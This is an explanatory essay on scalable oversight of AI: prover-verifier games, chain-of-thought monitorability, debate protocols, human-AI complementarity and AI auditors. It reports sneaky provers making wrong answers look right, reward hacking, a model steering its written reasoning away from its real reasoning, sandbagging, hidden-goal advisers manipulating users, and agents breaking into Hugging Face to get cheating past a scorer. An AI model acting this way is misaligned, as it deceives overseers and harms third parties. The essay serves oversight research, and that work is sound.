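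The method failed when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and training became unstable. On a problem about finding the age of a girl's father, the prover wrote a long run of filler and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers didn't tune each size separately, so better settings might have helped.

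### People and the sneaky prover

The same problem about the father shows how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover found Shawna's age correctly and then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By round 3, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is right, so the reader has to go back to the question to notice that the first step should multiply by 3.

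Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, though their accuracy remained fairly high. This was a pilot study in which ten people had at most one minute per solution, and the researchers say its design had some flaws. The participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline, although practice would have made them more accurate.

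If the decline is real, it limits how much the game can help a human overseer. Unlike the verifier, people aren't retrained after each round of sneaky solutions. The game helped them judge a prover rewarded for being correct, but the same training also produced sneaky solutions that were harder for them to catch. A person who doesn't know which kind of prover wrote a solution therefore can't treat its clarity as a sign that it is right. The sneaky prover could still be useful in research, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to produce subtle flaws for training critics, much like the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT.

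All of this depended on having the right answer to every training problem, because those answers determined which solutions should earn the helpful reward and which the sneaky one. Even then, solutions were checked only by their final number, so faulty reasoning that reached the right number counted as correct. The problems were also easy and their solutions fairly standard. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects with known answers would carry over to subjects without them, but they didn't test this.

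### The legibility tax

The 20-percentage-point gap between the two trained provers is an example of a **legibility tax**, the accuracy a system loses when its developers train it to be checkable. Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might overstate the tax because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. Text that helps a model find an answer may explain it poorly. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its work into a readable argument.

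Kim and Lee train a solver only for correct answers and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution for a small verifier and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct, but the prover no longer has to be correct every time. This seems better, since a system can make mistakes and still be easy to check.

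On 1,024 grade-school problems, 57.0% of the solver's answers and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. They note that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may be another cause of the lower accuracy. The models were small and old by 2026 standards, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

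The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but a program that simply copied the answer would have lost no accuracy either. The accuracy result therefore doesn't show whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, and Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second of two rounds.

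When the solver is wrong, the translator in Kim and Lee's theoretical game has to make the best possible case for the wrong answer, and the verifier is the only protection. In the actual training, Kim and Lee gave a negative reward to convincing versions of wrong answers. But with the settings they report, a version that convinced the verifier less than average lost 2 points, and one that convinced it more than average always lost less, so the translator still had some incentive to make wrong answers look right.

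### Does written reasoning show the real reasoning?

Kim and Lee use "faithful" to mean only that the translator's answer matches the solver's. The solver may have reached that answer in a completely different way. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, but it matters more if an overseer wants to know whether a coding agent cheated on a test, because the finished code may not show the cheating.

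Current reasoning models write working text, called a **chain of thought**, before they answer. The text is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can read that process directly, so researchers often measure **monitorability** instead. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines this as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model.

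In one kind of test, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without a hint and see whether the answers change. The monitor then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In other tests, the monitor must identify the steps a model took on a problem that can be solved in only a few ways, or judge whether a coding agent cheated. OpenAI's score for these tests is essentially the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

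Results from 2025 were fairly encouraging. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to make models much harder to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could perform as well as a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. It called the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

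In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable widely released model. It was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths, except in two groups of tests, one about health questions and one about destructive actions. In those tests, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the intervention.

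In the shop, this would be like a developer remarking that patch C looks fine and the model then approving it with a paragraph about its tidy structure. Even if every sentence in the paragraph were true, a reader would have no way of knowing that the model would have rejected the patch without the remark.

Astra was easier to monitor in some respects. Monitors given only its actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra's final answers to the health questions acknowledged the intervention more often. But monitors given everything generally did worse with Astra. OpenAI says its concerns are largely based on tests that told the model to evade monitoring, but the sparse reasoning and independent-looking rationales appeared in tests without that instruction.

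### Control over the chain of thought

A model that can control what it writes in its chain of thought could also leave things out. Earlier in 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities tested this control by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a particular word. Most models failed more than 90% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", wrote it several times, noted the mistake and then wrote it four more times. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made models much less able to control their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents the models' lack of control as good news.

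Astra's results were the opposite of both findings. It followed such instructions 60.9% of the time for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning. In one example, researchers asked it a history question and told it to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it answered the question correctly.

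That answer can't have depended on the written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could, and that this ability rose along with its control, though the cause was still under investigation. It found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, which suggests that some of the reasoning for harder tasks would still be visible. A commentary on the system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that the evidence doesn't justify OpenAI's confidence on this point. Failing to find hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than showing that a task can't be done without readable reasoning.

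### Why OpenAI keeps graders away from the chain of thought

OpenAI's policy is not to show a model's chain of thought to the automated graders, which are models that score outputs during reinforcement learning. Suppose a coding agent writes in its chain of thought "the tests only try two codes, so I'll handle just those two" and then does so. If a grader penalises that sentence, the agent can earn more reward either by not cheating or by not writing the sentence. If the grader can't detect the cheating in the code itself, leaving out the sentence is enough. The training would then remove the overseer's evidence without stopping the cheating.

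The prover-verifier game has this problem because the verifier scores the prover's chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues themselves warn that optimising the chain of thought could make a model better at hiding its intentions. This is a second reason to prefer a separate translator, since developers can train the translator to write checkable arguments without grading the solver's reasoning.

OpenAI accidentally broke its policy by letting graders see the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. Its investigation found no clear damage to monitorability, and Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

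Hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't ensure that it stays informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading affected Astra's reasoning, but the reasoning still became harder to monitor. Several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

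According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company was evaluating monitorability both during training and before deployment. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI had also engaged Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to spend four months testing several claims about its models, including the claim that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert oversight would be detectable. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

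## Does a judge decide better after hearing AI systems disagree?

A judge who reads only one system's explanation relies on that system to mention any flaw. In a debate, a second system earns reward by pointing the flaw out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

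The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A false conclusion must depend on at least one false step, and an opponent who finds that step can narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. Suppose Alice, the system that wrote patch A for the online shop, claims that no order can use a discount code twice. Bob, her opponent, replies that entering SAVE10, FREESHIP, SAVE10 applies the SAVE10 discount twice. Alice insists that the patch refuses the third code. Bob points to the line that compares each code only with the one entered just before. The developer reads that line and rules for Bob, without studying the rest of the patch.

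The judge sees only one line of argument out of a huge tree of possible ones. If both sides choose their best moves, that line is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go, who can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

### What the comparison with complexity theory assumes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way:

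| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 such steps.

The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a quick test that the judge can apply to a question q and some statements. A single system can convince the judge of any answer that has a short proof, meaning that there is some x for which H(q, x) comes out true. These problems form the class NP. With an opponent, the condition becomes

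∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

Alice has an opening statement that leaves her with an answer to any reply Bob makes, at every turn, until the judge rules for her. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long that takes.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime-counting game, for example, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies H without error, whereas people make mistakes and can be misled. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy, and say that only experiments can show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting. In their small experiment, the debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten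 digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, but these debaters could not lie about what a pixel showed.

### Obfuscated arguments

When debaters have limited computing power, one can easily make a false argument whose error is very hard for the other to locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which one.

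This is called an **obfuscated argument**. Bob can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long and correct argument, so the judge can't simply side with him. The problem also arose outside number theory, without prompting, in earlier experiments in which people played the debaters.

One possible solution is for the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side needs a manageable number of steps even if its opponent can use exponentially many. However, writing out the whole argument for a large change to a program would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may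 be far too long to write down even when the AI system's own computation is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol keeps the debate short by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice gives an answer and breaks her argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob states how probable he thinks each subclaim is.
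3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains an amount proportional to the error's size, and Bob loses the same amount. If she gets the direction wrong, she loses and he gains.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the flaw hasn't helped her. Bob can also say that her conclusion is certainly false, because one of the ten is always wrong.

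The main theorem generalises this. Whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can stop it from winning on average without using much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is **stable**. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related.

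Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Fifty of them would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority disappears at most 4% of the time, four times the chance for a single study, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, there could still always be a wrong step somewhere, and the conclusion would always fail, so ρ is 100. A judge can't distinguish this proof from an obfuscated argument.

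The protocol rejects an honest prover's correct answer if she has only unstable arguments for it. An unstable argument for a wrong answer still loses on average, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness but not for safety. It seems better for an oversight method to reject correct answers than to accept wrong ones, but the stability requirement may exclude a lot of valuable work, such as software that a single mistake can break.

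The theorem concerns what happens when both sides play well, and it relies on the human verdict in the last round being right, so it doesn't show that real training would work. It also guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate with d levels of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 this is 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth up to 1, so detecting it could take a great many debates. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that was caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

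A judge can reach a correct verdict and still come away with a misleading picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that requiring debaters to make accurate statements doesn't control what else the transcript conveys. In the shop, debaters could correctly establish that patch B stores every code used with an order. If they also dwelt on the tests that B had passed, the developer might not think to try two requests at once.

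### The 2024 experiments

Debate is usually compared with **consultancy**, in which one system argues for an answer without an opponent and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that oversight of a deployed model often has this form too.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the QuALITY reading questions from the sandwiching experiment, but hid the story from the judges. The debaters could read it, and a program marked which of their quotations really appeared in it. Each question had two possible answers:

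| Percentage of answers correct | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

The researchers also made the systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model predicted the judge would like most. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging for training, since a debater trained to win would become more persuasive. But debaters could have invented a different story if their quotations had not been checked, and their only advantage over the judges was having read the text.

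Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, using language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate usually also beat having the judge answer alone, although judges did even better when they could read the text. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge saw everything, debate gave small gains or none. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not improve significantly, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse than it did alone. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

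The pattern suggests that much of the gain in 2024 came from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked. Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. So the 2024 study included a version in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

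### Code and logic puzzles with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to tasks where the judge sees all the information. It used 976 programming-competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule behind some example grids and apply it to a new one. A proposer solves the problem and argues for its solution. A critic, which is the same model in another role, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic, but the proposer still defends its own solution. This makes it a fairer comparison than a consultant who has to lie half the time.

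They measured the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct:

| Judge | Accuracy | F1, correct solutions | F1, wrong solutions | Macro-F1 |
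|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Accepts 63 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones | 81% | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The accuracies differ by only 11 percentage points, but macro-F1 shows that the judge who accepts everything is no use for finding errors.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself:

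| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checks: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
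| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, because it tended to reject correct solutions when it had seen no arguments, and its largest change after debate was to accept more of them. Wrongly accepting a solution is usually the worse mistake in training, because it rewards the generator for flawed work, whereas wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward.

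Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, a single independent check that takes much less computation than a full debate. Leaving out the rebuttals produced the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases in these three pairings. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant that argued independently for its own solution did not help as much.

### When a critic helps the judge

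Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage". The critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In the shop, a judge who hears that patch B crashes on an empty order should submit an empty order to test the claim, since merely repeating the critic's report adds nothing.

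Both parts of the condition held in the three pairings that improved, and both failed in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge and the judges checked solutions less often after hearing a critic. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at recognising a correct solution than at writing one, so that advantage alone wasn't enough to produce an improvement.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They found the condition in the same results it explains. Its two parts always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The pairings that improved also involved the most capable models. Developers can still measure both parts before relying on a critic, as Elasky and colleagues recommend.

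The judges who benefited ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer who used the critic's verdict directly would have done about as well. A judge is worth adding mainly when the critic might be mistaken or dishonest. These critics were free to agree or disagree, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a judge would resist a critic that was trying to mislead it.

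### Training with debate

The purpose of the 2018 proposal was to train debaters by reinforcement learning, but none of these experiments did that. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family as both generator and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

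Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (**reward hacking**). With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak through many further training steps. A model rewarded directly for right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

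The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge further, the generator learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the generator answer the critique offset this. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

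Other training results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), also on mathematics, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A key difference in set-up, they say, is that the model in that study could already solve most of its problems before training, and they think this is why the researchers weakened it by restricting its reasoning. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs, and found that a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Whether debate training limits or increases reward hacking may depend on the experimental set-up, and the evidence so far comes largely from mathematics.

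### A newer test with people and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

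Debate improved people's accuracy, but only to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% on a different task, where they could rely on verified quotations.

Language models had mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant. These results don't directly test the condition that Elasky and colleagues proposed, because Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, whereas the critics in the code and logic experiments could agree with the proposer.

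## What can human judges still add when AI systems do the checking?

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who had read a debate were right less often than GPT-5.2 was before reading one. When a model judges better than people do, involving a person can make the verdict worse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss from working together.

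**Human-AI complementarity** means that a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Suppose an AI reviewer judges 88 of 100 patches correctly and a developer judges 75 correctly. If the developer also misjudges the 12 patches that the AI gets wrong, choosing between their verdicts cannot beat 88. If the developer gets 8 of those 12 right, choosing the correct verdict every time they disagree would give 96, but that requires a way to tell whom to trust.

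One solution is to give people the cases where the AI is least confident. Accuracy then rises by

share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them).

People can therefore improve the result even if they are worse overall, as long as they are better on the cases they receive.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chat model. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate, with labels from high-quality human raters as the right answers. The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that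 gave that verdict.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The 475 people in the first test, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but combining people and the AI also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

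They then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it handled badly itself. Nine groups saw different parts of its output, and a tenth worked unaided. These are some of the results for individual raters on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
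| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts often accepted its mistakes, which researchers call **over-reliance**, even though the interface warned them in several places that the output could mislead. Their gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. Only the version with search results and evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. An AI code reviewer built on the same principle would show the developer the relevant lines and a test to run, without giving a verdict.

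When more people rated the sentences with this evidence, their majority vote brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. The researchers compared this with unaided ratings from the first test, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In a later test, unaided individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority vote with the AI's ratings gave 90.3%. In that later test, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and seeing the AI's full output made raters less accurate.

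The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The published percentages work out to about 236 AI mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where the AI's confidence was above 62%. Human raters would not review those sentences, so even perfect raters could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### Warning people about a manipulative adviser

An AI system can also help people resist another AI system's influence. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking to an AI adviser. Half the advisers had a hidden goal, and their users chose the option that served it 65.4% of the time. When a second, weaker model read the conversation and sent the user private warnings, the rate fell to 30.4%.

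The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take good advice from honest advisers. In the hiring task, the second model sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then by these figures the warnings do more good than harm only when more than about 20% of advisers are manipulative. In the experiment, half of them were. The share in everyday use is presumably far lower, though being manipulated may well be worse than ignoring good advice.

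### When judges expect the model to be right

Overseers often know that the model they are checking is usually right. To study how this affects their judgement, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

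The group with this guidance answered 73% of questions correctly and the other group 74%, not a significant difference. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, which is weak evidence that it was right if their research was unlikely to expose an error. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise confidence in GPT-4's answer from 75% to only 79%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 63%, because it would drop to zero for the fifth that research exposed. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests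 that they gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the model. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have tended to fail on questions where the available material misleads people too.

The guidance was also poor. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 is an old model and the participants were not experts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how experts would do with better help.

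Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and a chat model each scored 57.2% on MMLU exam questions when working alone and 75.4% when working together. Participants did best on questions where they sent the model no messages, and the more messages they sent, the less likely they were to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, though the pattern may instead have arisen because harder questions led to longer conversations.

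A rough calculation supports this. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-choice questions might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they instead accept the model's answer on the other 57%, and the model is right 57.2% of the time, their score rises to about 75.6%. This almost exactly matches the measured result, even though the calculation assumes no cross-examination of the model. Deferring like this is a form of complementarity, but it provides no oversight of answers that people don't already know. Deferring also can't explain the gains on the QuALITY reading questions, since participants had no time to read the whole story.

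A judge can also reach the right verdict without finding the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets to test for this, in subjects from medicine to coding. Experts marked long solutions as correct or flawed and, in most of the datasets, identified the errors. A judge has to say whether a solution is flawed and what is wrong with it. Some coding examples include an argument with the right verdict on a program that doesn't identify the program's real errors. The researchers tested models up to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, and found that performance varied enough for weaker models to serve as the overseer in future experiments. They did not test whether people supervising a model find the real errors.

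### METR's AI investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, partly to learn how to get their cheating past the test's scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

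The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, one person would need about 30 years of full-time work to read them. So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack (Mother Jones, 2026, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*).

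METR called these analysis agents "often-unreliable". Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described their analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Semafor describes a case in which an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to try to fool Hugging Face, and the analysis agent did not clearly identify this as malicious. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first agent might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the attacking agents were coordinating.

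The second review made the account less accurate, and the human investigators recognised both accounts as too charitable. They could because they had looked at this case closely, which they could not do for every transcript. In their report, they warn that the analysis agents may have made errors nobody caught and probably influenced the investigators' own impressions. They did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

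### How often AI auditors miss misbehaviour

Hall and Thompson measured how reliable such auditors are by testing several models on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. Some transcripts showed reward hacking, and others showed agents hiding their abilities (sandbagging). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Hall also does research at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones, and one of the auditors was an Anthropic model. Two newer Anthropic models refused the task.

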